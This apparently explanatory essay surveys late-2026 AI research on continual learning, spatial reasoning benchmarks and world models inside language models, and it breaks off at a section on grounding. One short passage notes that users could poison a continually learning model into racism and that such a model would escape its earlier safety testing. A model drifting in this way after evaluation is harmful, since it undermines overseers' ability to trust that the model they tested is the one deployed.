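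Training an LLM separately on every document is slow. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI released in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and immediately predict the changes that such training would make to the LLM's weights. The network outputs these changes as a LoRA, or low-rank adapter, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

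Doc-to-LoRA could store a fact planted in a text over four times as long as the LLM's context window, and the LLM then recalled it almost perfectly. A reader called mishka cited this to Byrnes as a sign that LLMs might not be at a permanent disadvantage. Byrnes thought it was clever but not real continual learning. The test supports him to some extent, because remembering a fact is much easier than acquiring a new way of thinking. But the adapter Doc-to-LoRA produces is a real change to the LLM's weights, and another reader suggested that a much larger one might hold more than facts. The more important question is whether many adapters can build on each other, as a student's courses do, which this test didn't measure.

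In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same training but don't change the model's weights. They train a small KV cache to replace the much larger one that a long document would normally produce. A server can load this "cartridge" for any user who asks about the document, which let the server handle 26 times as much traffic with no loss of quality. Lampinen notes that a model can sometimes combine compressed caches from different collections of documents, so they could be useful for continual learning as well as for saving money.

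Context may also protect old skills while the weights change. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (Chan, 2026) tests the idea that training updates a model's weights more selectively when the model can identify the current task from its context. The two-weight network shows how this could work. If we add a third input that is 1 during task B and 0 during task A, with a weight that starts at zero, training on task B splits the correction equally between w₁ and the new weight, so w₁ rises only to 0.75. The output on task A then becomes 1.25 instead of 1.5, halving the error.

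### Architectures that update while running

A third approach continues training while the model is in use. In TTT-E2E, a design that NVIDIA describes, the model predicts the next tokens of a long text as it reads and adjusts some of its weights, just as it would in pretraining. Its developers choose starting weights from which these adjustments will be useful. This process compresses the text's content into a fixed number of weights, so the model needs ordinary attention only for the most recent part.

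The researchers tested versions with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context got longer, TTT-E2E kept pace with full attention in predicting text, while its time per token stayed constant. Other efficient designs did worse on one measure or the other. NVIDIA compares this with a person's memory of their first machine learning lecture. They have probably forgotten the lecturer's first word but still benefit from what they understood.

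That is closer to the neocortex than a KV cache is, and it has a similar drawback, since compression loses exact details that full attention could look up. K3 has over 900 times as many parameters as the models in these tests, so it isn't clear whether the method would work as well at that size. The experiments measured prediction within one long text. To learn over months, a system would have to keep the changed weights from one text to the next, and catastrophic forgetting could become a problem again.

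### What deployed systems do now

Most LLM products in late 2026 combine fixed weights with written memory. A user's praise may end up in a saved note, but the weights usually change for everyone at once, when the company releases a new model.

Some companies have shortened the time between model updates. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its Composer model on how people use it and has released updates as often as every five hours. This is continual learning in the ordinary sense, because experience after the main training leads to lasting improvement. But all users share the same weights, and the company decides what counts as success, so Composer gets better at programming in general without necessarily learning how a particular team likes to work.

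*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a hypothetical in which Anthropic retrains its model every month on successful Claude Code sessions. It objects that retraining would improve the model's general knowledge, but the model's knowledge of the current situation would still exist only in the KV cache, whereas an employee improves both at once. Saved notes fill part of this gap, though they capture facts like "the client hates blue" better than a feel for what the client will like.

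Giving every user a separate model has practical drawbacks. At four bits per weight, one copy of K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a server can't easily process requests from different users together if each user has different weights. Adapters would be much smaller. Lampinen thinks that costs like these, rather than any failure of the methods, often prevent companies from combining notes, retrieval and distillation. If so, cheaper models would bring continual learning closer without a new architecture.

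Companies also have a safety reason to keep the weights fixed. According to Transformer, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation. Chan adds that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. A model that kept learning after passing its safety tests would need to be tested again.

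## Spatial reasoning

Some of what people learn on the job is hard to save in a note because it concerns space, such as how to load a van or reverse a trailer. Two friends carrying a sofa into an unfamiliar flat have to perceive the layout of the rooms, mentally rotate the sofa to see whether it will fit through a door, work out which way is "left" for the person at the other end, and find their way back to the van. In 2024, LLMs were far behind people at all four skills. The gap has narrowed a lot since then, and on one test of layout it has closed.

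### How people keep track of space

Place cells and grid cells help the brain keep track of position, even in the dark. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that rats have place cells, which each fire at a single spot. In 2005, a group led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells, which each fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern.

One grid cell can't identify a position because its pattern repeats, but several with different spacings can. For example, suppose three cells all fire at the start of a corridor and then every 3, 4 and 5 metres. An animal 7 metres along is 1 metre past the first cell's last peak, 3 past the second's and 2 past the third's. No other whole number of metres below 60 gives that combination.

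In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of figures made from ten cubes and asked whether the two drawings showed the same figure from different angles or a figure and its mirror image. People took about one second when the figures had the same orientation, and roughly another second for every 60 degrees between them. This suggests that people turn a mental image at a steady speed. The speed was about the same for turns in depth as for turns in the plane of the page, so people were apparently not just comparing flat drawings. Later research found that people also use other strategies on such tests, so even people don't rely on imagery alone.

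### Scores in 2024

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real rooms. On a sample of 400 questions, people scored 79% and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. People scored 94% to 100% on questions about layout and the order in which objects appeared. Their overall score implies that they averaged at most 54% on estimates of sizes and distances, where the model's scores were much closer to theirs.

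Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted classic psychological tests into a benchmark called SPACE. The table gives scores on the versions that used images:

| Task | People | Best model, 2024 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right map after a video tour | 96.6% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Recognise a rotated block figure | 78.5% | 33.3% | 25% |
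| Say where an object is from another viewpoint | 80.0% | 28.0% | 25% |
| Point from one landmark to another | 82.8% | 32.0% | 25% |

Models also had to navigate a simulated environment after watching a tour of it. On a 100-point scale that penalises detours, the best model scored 7.4 for retracing the route and 6.4 for finding a shortcut.

### The strongest models of autumn 2026

Sina's *OpenAI应用研究主管谈空间推理，称Astra已补上人类少数优势* (2026) reports that Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, said when GPT-6 Astra came out in September that humans no longer led in spatial reasoning. An independent researcher had just announced that Astra solved all of his spatial puzzles, which earlier LLMs had always got wrong. Larger tests support Power's claim for some spatial skills but not others.

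The best evidence for Power concerns layout. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model looks at about 20 photos of a flat and draws its floor plan. Random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586, Astra scored 0.497 and Kimi K3 0.295. GPT-5.5, one of the three best models when the test came out in May, scored 0.362. The human figure is less certain than the others because it covers only 12 of the 50 flats. The score depends mostly on which rooms connect, so a model can do well without knowing how big the rooms are. A mirror-image plan loses no points.

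Models are worse at judging distances and sizes than at judging how objects are arranged. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models several photos of a scene and had them place a three-dimensional box around each listed object. Astra scored 81.4% for the relative arrangement of the boxes but only 58.7% for their positions and sizes in metres. Every model had this gap in indoor, tabletop and outdoor scenes. In one room, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7 for the arrangement even though its boxes were off by an average of 1.82 metres. People might not do much better, since estimates in metres were also their weak point in VSI-Bench.

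Recent evidence about mental rotation is scarcer, because many of the new tests move the camera instead of turning an object. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models estimate camera movements from images. Astra's rotation estimates were off by 17 degrees on average, and Gemini 4 Argon's by 18 or 19. On the rotation questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), Astra was right 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro (70%).

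Astra did much better at finding mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture, which requires matching a photo of an object to drawings that may show it from another angle. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), it found about 80% of the errors in a test by the research group Epoch AI. The best model of November 2025 found 28%.

Models still have difficulty taking another viewpoint. When Wu and colleagues asked for directions as seen from an object in the scene, the best model, Qwen3.8-Max, was right 60.3% of the time and Astra 50.8%. The object's viewpoint was also the hardest for general-purpose models in *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict spatial changes. All the models scored far below people there, but those the paper names, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are weaker than the autumn's best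 models.

*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation by putting seven models in simulated buildings where they could move around, open cupboards and carry things. To count the mugs in a home, for instance, a model had to search every room without counting any mug twice. An attempt succeeded only if the model gave the right answer and had made the observations needed to reach it. Astra succeeded in 69.2% of 250 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, in 19.2%, compared with 84.0% for people on a sample of 100.

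Astra also used fewer actions than people, 44 on average against 54. But when it had apparently seen everything it needed, it still answered wrongly 16% of the time, compared with 4% for people. So people's remaining lead on this test comes partly from how they use the views they have collected.

### What a correct map changes

Wu and colleagues tried to test seeing a room separately from planning a path through it. Each model saw photos of a room, a starting point and a target, and had to plan a path that ended within a metre of the target without hitting anything. In some trials the model first made its own map, a list of boxes with coordinates, and in others the researchers gave it a correct one.

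| Model | Photos only | With its own map | With a correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5% | 35.5% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 15.6% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.8% | 18.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.5% | 11.0% | 66.2% |

Most of Astra's failures therefore came from misjudging where things were. Researchers found that a network trained on taxi routes could give good directions without a good map, but it is hard to avoid a table without knowing where it is. Because the map in the experiment contained numbers, the results also show that Astra can reason well about space once someone has turned it into symbols.

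Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024. When Gemini 1.5 Pro drew its own map on a ten-by-ten grid, its accuracy at comparing distances rose from 46% to 56%. A correct map of the same size raised it only to 66%. The tasks differ, but models seem to have become better at using maps as well as making them.

### Three possible causes

One possible cause is the image encoder, the network that cuts a picture into patches and turns them into vectors for the LLM. Developers have often trained encoders to match pictures with captions. The caption "a lamp and a chair" fits a picture whether the lamp is on the left or the right, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve positions.

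On the viewpoint task in the SPACE benchmark, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 28.0% when it saw a picture of the objects and 67.5% when it read their positions as an array of characters. People scored 80% with the picture and 75% with the array. The model could apparently do much of the reasoning but couldn't get the information it needed from the picture. *SpatialMind* (2026) adds geometric features to the model's input, reports consistent gains for models of two sizes, and attributes the gains to these features.

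But encoders must keep some information about position. Wu and colleagues showed four models two layouts, one correct and one with objects moved, alongside photos of the real scene. The models chose the correct layout at least 95% of the time. Checking a layout is easier than producing one, because the model only has to detect a mismatch. The models seem to lack precise depth information. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol each object's distance from the camera, its score for positions and sizes in metres rose by 18.1 points.

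Another possible cause is that LLMs reason in words, which describe shapes poorly. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step, its average score on VSI-Bench fell by about 4%, although the same instruction helped slightly with general questions about videos. This is weak evidence about current models, because developers now train models to reason at length and Google had not trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to do so.

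Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol revise its layouts, and in some trials also gave it a drawing of its previous attempt. The drawing made no difference, although it should have helped if words were the main obstacle. However, it contained no new measurements, and a person who had misjudged a distance might not have spotted the mistake from such a drawing either.

The third suspect is training data. Most pictures on the internet show a scene from one position and come without measurements, while a child sees the same room from thousands of angles and walks through it. This is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can add spatial data and leave the architecture alone. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on up to 50,000 spatial examples with worked reasoning:

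| Test | Before | After 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten other spatial benchmarks | 61.0% | 65.1% |
| Relative arrangement of boxes | 42.5% | 54.7% |
| Positions and sizes in metres | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| Navigation | 8.1% | 10.4% |

The model also improved on all eight general tests of images, so the training didn't just teach it one format. The architecture did not change, so it had not been the limit on these skills. Specialized training has raised scores on VSI-Bench too. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0 for a system built on a model of only 4 billion parameters, compared with 45.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The score of 73.0 is close to the human 79%, although the human figure comes from a smaller set of questions.

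More spatial data doesn't reliably produce a general spatial ability. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, models with special spatial training scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, where guessing would score 25.9%. All the general-purpose models scored higher. *Ψ-0.6* (2026) describes a model that trained on 10,000 spatial questions and became good at some kinds, but stayed near chance on questions where the camera turned on the spot. Its developers suspect that the training examples for these questions came from too few different scenes. The variety of scenes may therefore matter more than the number of examples, and people see many different scenes just by moving around.

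### Folding a cube in two ways

A spatial problem can be solved without imagery. For example, six squares labelled A to F form a staircase shape that folds into a cube. B is to the right of A, C is below B, D is to the right of C, E is below D, and F is to the right of E. The problem is to find which square ends up opposite A.

Someone using mental imagery might leave A on the table and fold B up to make the right-hand wall. C swings round to become the front wall. D is now attached to the top edge of C, so it folds over to become the lid, opposite A.

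The other method doesn't need a picture. It uses three directions for each square: where its outer side faces (n), and where the right (r) and top (t) of the page point after folding. Crossing a fold to the right changes (n, r, t) to (r, −n, t), where the minus sign means the opposite direction. Crossing a fold downwards changes it to (−t, r, n). Square A starts with its outer side facing down.

| Square | Step | Outer side (n) | Page right (r) | Page top (t) |
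|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | down | right | back |
| B | right | right | up | back |
| C | down | front | up | right |
| D | right | up | back | right |
| E | down | left | back | up |
| F | right | back | right | up |

D faces up and A faces down, so they are opposite. The table also shows that B is opposite E and C is opposite F. Many people would find it hard to picture all of this at once. A model can fill in the table in its chain of thought or write a short program to do it. Astra did something similar when it turned unfamiliar games into what ARC Prize calls compact symbolic models.

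Shepard and Metzler's figures can also be compared symbolically, by writing three arms of each figure, in order, as vectors a, b and c and calculating a·(b × c). Arms one unit long that point right, up and towards the viewer give 1. Mirroring the figure left to right changes the result to −1, but rotating it does not change the result. The calculation takes as long for a turn of 10 degrees as for one of 170, whereas people take longer for larger turns. Response times could therefore help show which method a system uses, although a model that first had to find the coordinates in a picture might still take longer over unusual angles.

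### Which skills need fast imagery?

The symbolic route suits skills that allow time to calculate and have reliable measurements. A chemist can use coordinates to decide whether two molecules are mirror images, and an engineer can check whether a part will fit without picturing it. Furniture assembly probably belongs here too. Astra's median time per answer in Epoch AI's IKEA test was about three minutes, the fastest of any model, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*. That is too slow to guide someone's hands as they work but fast enough to find out why a shelf wobbles.

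Catching a ball, steering through a crowd and tackling an opponent require fast spatial processing. This processing need not be visual, since people blind from birth also find their way around. An LLM that controls a robot can complete a task correctly but much too slowly. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in all 200 simulated trials of tasks such as moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, but the test runs took about 13 minutes on average, while a person would need a few seconds.

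Slowness also limits how much a robot can practise. A robot that takes 13 minutes per attempt can practise about 110 times a day, while a person who takes ten seconds can practise 360 times in an hour. Developers can run many simulated robots at once, but this helps less with a task found only in one workshop than with a common task like moving dishes.

The difference in speed may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks LLMs first and second in robot control, ahead of every system designed for it. Playground still describes robots as slow. If progress continues at the current pace, however, it expects the top system a year from now to complete about 90% of the most difficult tasks in a major test of real robots, and to take only minutes over them. Developers could also use an LLM's slow, correct solutions to train a smaller network that responds quickly, a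 little like a learner driver who first thinks through every turn of the wheel and later parks without thinking about it.

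## World models inside language models

A robot that needs 13 minutes for each attempt at a task would learn faster if it could simulate some of the attempts first. People do this constantly, as when two friends imagine a sofa jammed in a doorway and choose another angle before they lift it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of reality and of its own possible actions, which lets people compare their options before they act. AI researchers usually trace the term "world model" to Craik, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026). The article also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

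### Three meanings of "world model"

Researchers have used "world model" for three abilities, and a system can have one without the others. A good taxi driver has all three. She knows which corner she is at, can work out where a left turn would take her, and still reaches the station when a street is closed.

In the weakest sense, a network has a world model if it represents the current situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, say that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can turn its internal activity into a simplified description of the situation. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents its position on a floor plan. The same kind of function must fail to find that position directly from the camera image, or the network has not learned anything. Good predictions are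 not enough to show that a program has a world model, since it could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table.

The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a system that predicts how its surroundings will change and how that depends on its actions. It estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), also titled *World Models*, split a game-playing agent into a large network that models the game and a small one that chooses the moves. An LLM can also be a world model, making its predictions in text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that reads a command or a tap on a phone screen and writes what the device would show next.

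To cope with the closed street, a system needs a map that stays coherent when conditions change. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test for this coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. A system should allow the same onward journeys after any two routes that end at the same corner, and it should distinguish between routes that end at different corners.

A simulator can replace some of the real practice needed to learn a skill, and a coherent map can be reused for tasks that were not in the training.

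### What Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor any image of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The researchers also removed one of the four possible opening moves, and every game that began with it, from the training data for a second copy. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't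 explain the result.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for probes of a network with random weights. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black.

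Othello-GPT might represent the board without using it to predict moves. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Judged against that board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06.

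In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

The coherence of the model's internal board depends on its training games. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves on Othello-GPT, it still produced nearly perfect games. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games, which contain only sensible moves, failed immediately.

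A network can also use what it learned about the board for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on Othello and then trained it to identify which colour had more discs. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design without the earlier training. But when the researchers gave it only a few examples of a new task, it tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, because its original task had done little to train it to tell them apart.

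### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NE, E". Some transformers trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, and others trained on random walks through the streets.

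The network that trained on shortest routes seemed to know the city. For new pairs of places, 99% of its routes were possible and 97% were the shortest. The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, as a roadwork crew might, and counted how many routes were still valid:

| Chance of replacing each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on wandering |
|---|---|---|
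| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The wandering network did much better. But when the researchers drew the map that best fitted its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the wandering network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's activity when the taxi was there. They could also change the taxi's encoded position. In a test with 200 scenes, the network then chose the move that would reach the goal from the new position 93% of the time, and never did so without the edit. A separate part of its activity encoded the direction to the destination.

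The network made illegal moves mainly because it mistook one intersection for another. It represents thousands of intersections with a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current position weakens on long rides that are still far from the goal, which are very rare in training, and the network can then confuse that position with another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Many mix-ups still lead to legal moves because the network gives similar representations to intersections that allow the same turns, a tendency that Vafa and colleagues had treated as a weakness in Othello.

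A network can still give good directions without an accurate internal map, though. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a network of the same size that had trained on slightly varied shortest routes. They could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections from its activity, and it completed 0.2% of rides when the researchers kept forcing bad turns, compared with 63.1% for the wandering network. The architecture was the same, so the difference came from the training data. The wandering network had trained on about three times as many rides, but it had also approached each intersection from many more directions.

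### Kepler or Newton?

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also applies to tides and falling apples. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to estimate the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its estimates for the other points were poor. In a larger version of the test, a program searched for the formula that best described the transformer's estimates and found a different, meaningless one for each sample of solar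 systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the program was run on estimates from a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the input was encoded. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

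They also changed how much of the past the network could see. With the last 100 positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, while its representation of the force was rougher. With only two positions, this was reversed. Two are enough for Newton's method, because

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − (GM rₜ/|rₜ|³)Δt².

The first two terms extend the path in a straight line at the latest speed, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Two points aren't enough to work out an ellipse without the law, so the network had to represent the force.

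The network with the longer memory made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Its model worked well for that task but would not help predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway through an orbit. Liu and colleagues showed that the short-memory network represents the force, but they did not test whether it could learn new physics tasks faster.

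The type of network also mattered in a simpler test from the 2025 study. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the test to tracking a frog on a row of lily pads. The network receives only the moves "left", "right" or "stay" and has to keep track of where the frog is. With five pads, the researchers gave each pad a random label and checked whether the network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that end on the same pad. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and the LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78. But the transformer did better than the LSTM at counting Othello discs.

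### What small networks show about frontier models

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface patterns. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, even if the network is small.

The failures are harder to apply to frontier models, because the orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while an LLM is trained on many texts about Newton. Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without labelling the values as forces. Masses are constant within one solar system, so a model only had to find that the values fall with the square of the distance. Most of the predictions were poor, which shows that a model that has learned a law can still fail to recognise where it applies. Late-2026 models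 are probably much better at this, since GPT-6 Astra worked out the unexplained rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The 2024 study also gave LLMs puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. There are only six ways to seat three people, so a current model can list them all in its chain of thought.

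A 2023 study found that models trained only on text, with up to 175 billion parameters, could not keep track of objects as they moved between boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters keep track of people and things in natural narratives better than human readers do. Such narratives are closer to what LLMs train on than the box task is.

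### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve enough different multi-step goals must have learned a simulator of its environment. The proof applies to any architecture, under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
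- The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the simulator from the agent's choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. A researcher asks a robot to push the door ten times and gives it a choice of two goals, opening the door at most four times or opening it more than four times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. A competent robot chooses "more than four" because that outcome is more likely. If the researcher repeats the task with higher thresholds, the robot switches to "at most" when the threshold reaches seven. The researcher can therefore estimate how often the door opens from the robot's choices, without looking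 inside the robot.

With longer goals, the estimate P̂ becomes more precise:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 with ten-step goals and 0.024 with thousand-step goals. This bound does not apply to an agent that only needs to get the next step right, because such an agent can know that pushing is better than pulling without knowing how often either works.

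In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate simulator even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

The theorem implies that an LLM agent with this kind of broad competence must have a world model. However, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or how much experience the agent needs to learn it. The amount of experience needed matters most for picking up a new skill.

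### LeCun's case for learning from video

Yann LeCun agrees that intelligent agents need world models but thinks LLMs are the wrong way to get them. The argument, as 蒋 reports it, runs roughly like this:

1. An intelligent agent has to foresee the consequences of its actions.
2. Text only describes the world. A child who watches a glass fall off a table learns something that a description leaves out.
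3. Predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful, because nobody can predict where each splinter of glass will land, and nobody needs to.
4. So AI should learn from video and action, and predict only an abstract summary of what happens next.

LeCun's design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, software hides part of a video, such as a rolling ball. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into vectors, and a second encoder, Ē, does the same for the hidden part y. A predictor P then estimates the second set of vectors from the first, without having to reconstruct the hidden part of the video. Training reduces the distance between the estimated and actual vectors, ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖.

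The encoders could make the distance zero without learning anything by giving every video the same vector. In Meta's video versions, Ē is a slowly updated copy of E that training does not adjust directly, which in practice prevents this collapse.

To use such a model for planning, developers also train it to predict how an action will change the vectors. A robot can then use the model to compare many possible actions and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Meta released V-JEPA 2, the best-known system of this kind, in June 2025. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. Randall Balestriero, who has developed JEPA models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract summaries contain what an agent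 needs.

Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, doubts that a model should discard so much detail. Dreamer 4 learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it. It then practiced by trial and error inside its own simulation and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. This is close to what Craik described, and it shows that simulated practice can replace some real practice. DeepMind's Genie 3 generates landscapes that a user can explore for a few minutes. Other agents can use it as a simulator, but it doesn't make plans itself.

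Investors take the approach seriously. LeCun left Meta in December 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised over a billion dollars in 2026.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports LeCun's first premise. Othello-GPT weakens the second, because it learned the board from move lists alone. But those lists contain everything needed to work out the board, whereas no text records exactly how a wet glass slips through someone's fingers. 蒋 cites the taxi study as evidence that language models have no mental map, but Beckmann and colleagues have since found one in the study's network trained on random routes.

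Results with robots don't yet support LeCun's view either, since two LLMs lead Playground's ranking. Both can process images, so the ranking doesn't show that text alone is enough. A compact model that predicts only what matters might also react much faster.

### Does anything store a model of the world?

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz rejects an assumption that LeCun shares with most of his critics, which is that people have world models. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, argues as follows:

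1. The brain exists to produce useful behaviour, and representing the world has no value in itself.
2. If the senses provide enough information to reconstruct the world, they provide enough to guide behaviour directly.
3. So the brain has no need to build a model in between.

In Barenholtz's view, an LLM stores no facts and no model of the world. It produces one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next. He thinks the brain does something similar with experiences and actions. For example, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that "the world is its own best model".

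This works best for tasks like walking through a door in plain sight, where only the next step matters and the agent can see what it needs as it goes. The theorem does not cover agents that face only such tasks. It is less convincing for choosing how to carry a sofa through a flat, because the consequences of a choice are not yet visible. Even when the input contains enough information to guide behaviour, the direct route from input to action may not be the easiest to learn. Othello-GPT could in principle have predicted the next move directly from the list of earlier moves, but training produced an intermediate representation of the board, and editing that representation changed the model's predictions.

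There is similar evidence from animals. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the place cells for the path ahead sometimes fire in sequence, first along one branch and then along the other. The rat's view from the fork doesn't explain that sequence, but an internal simulator of the maze would.

A system that can generate the board or the maze when needed has what Craik meant by a model. This would be true even if, as Barenholtz could argue, none of this is a stored picture of the world, only activity that the brain or network generates when needed.

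## What senses and a body add

A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but no text determines how coffee smells or how hard to turn a stiff key. People who conclude that AI needs senses or a body may be making any of three claims:

- Grounding: words mean nothing to a system that has no contact with the things they stand for.
- Embodiment: thinking itself depends on having a body.
- Physical practice: a learner can acquire some skills only by practising them in the physical world.

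One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a physicist who becomes paralysed can still think about black holes but can't learn to juggle.

### A dictionary and an octopus

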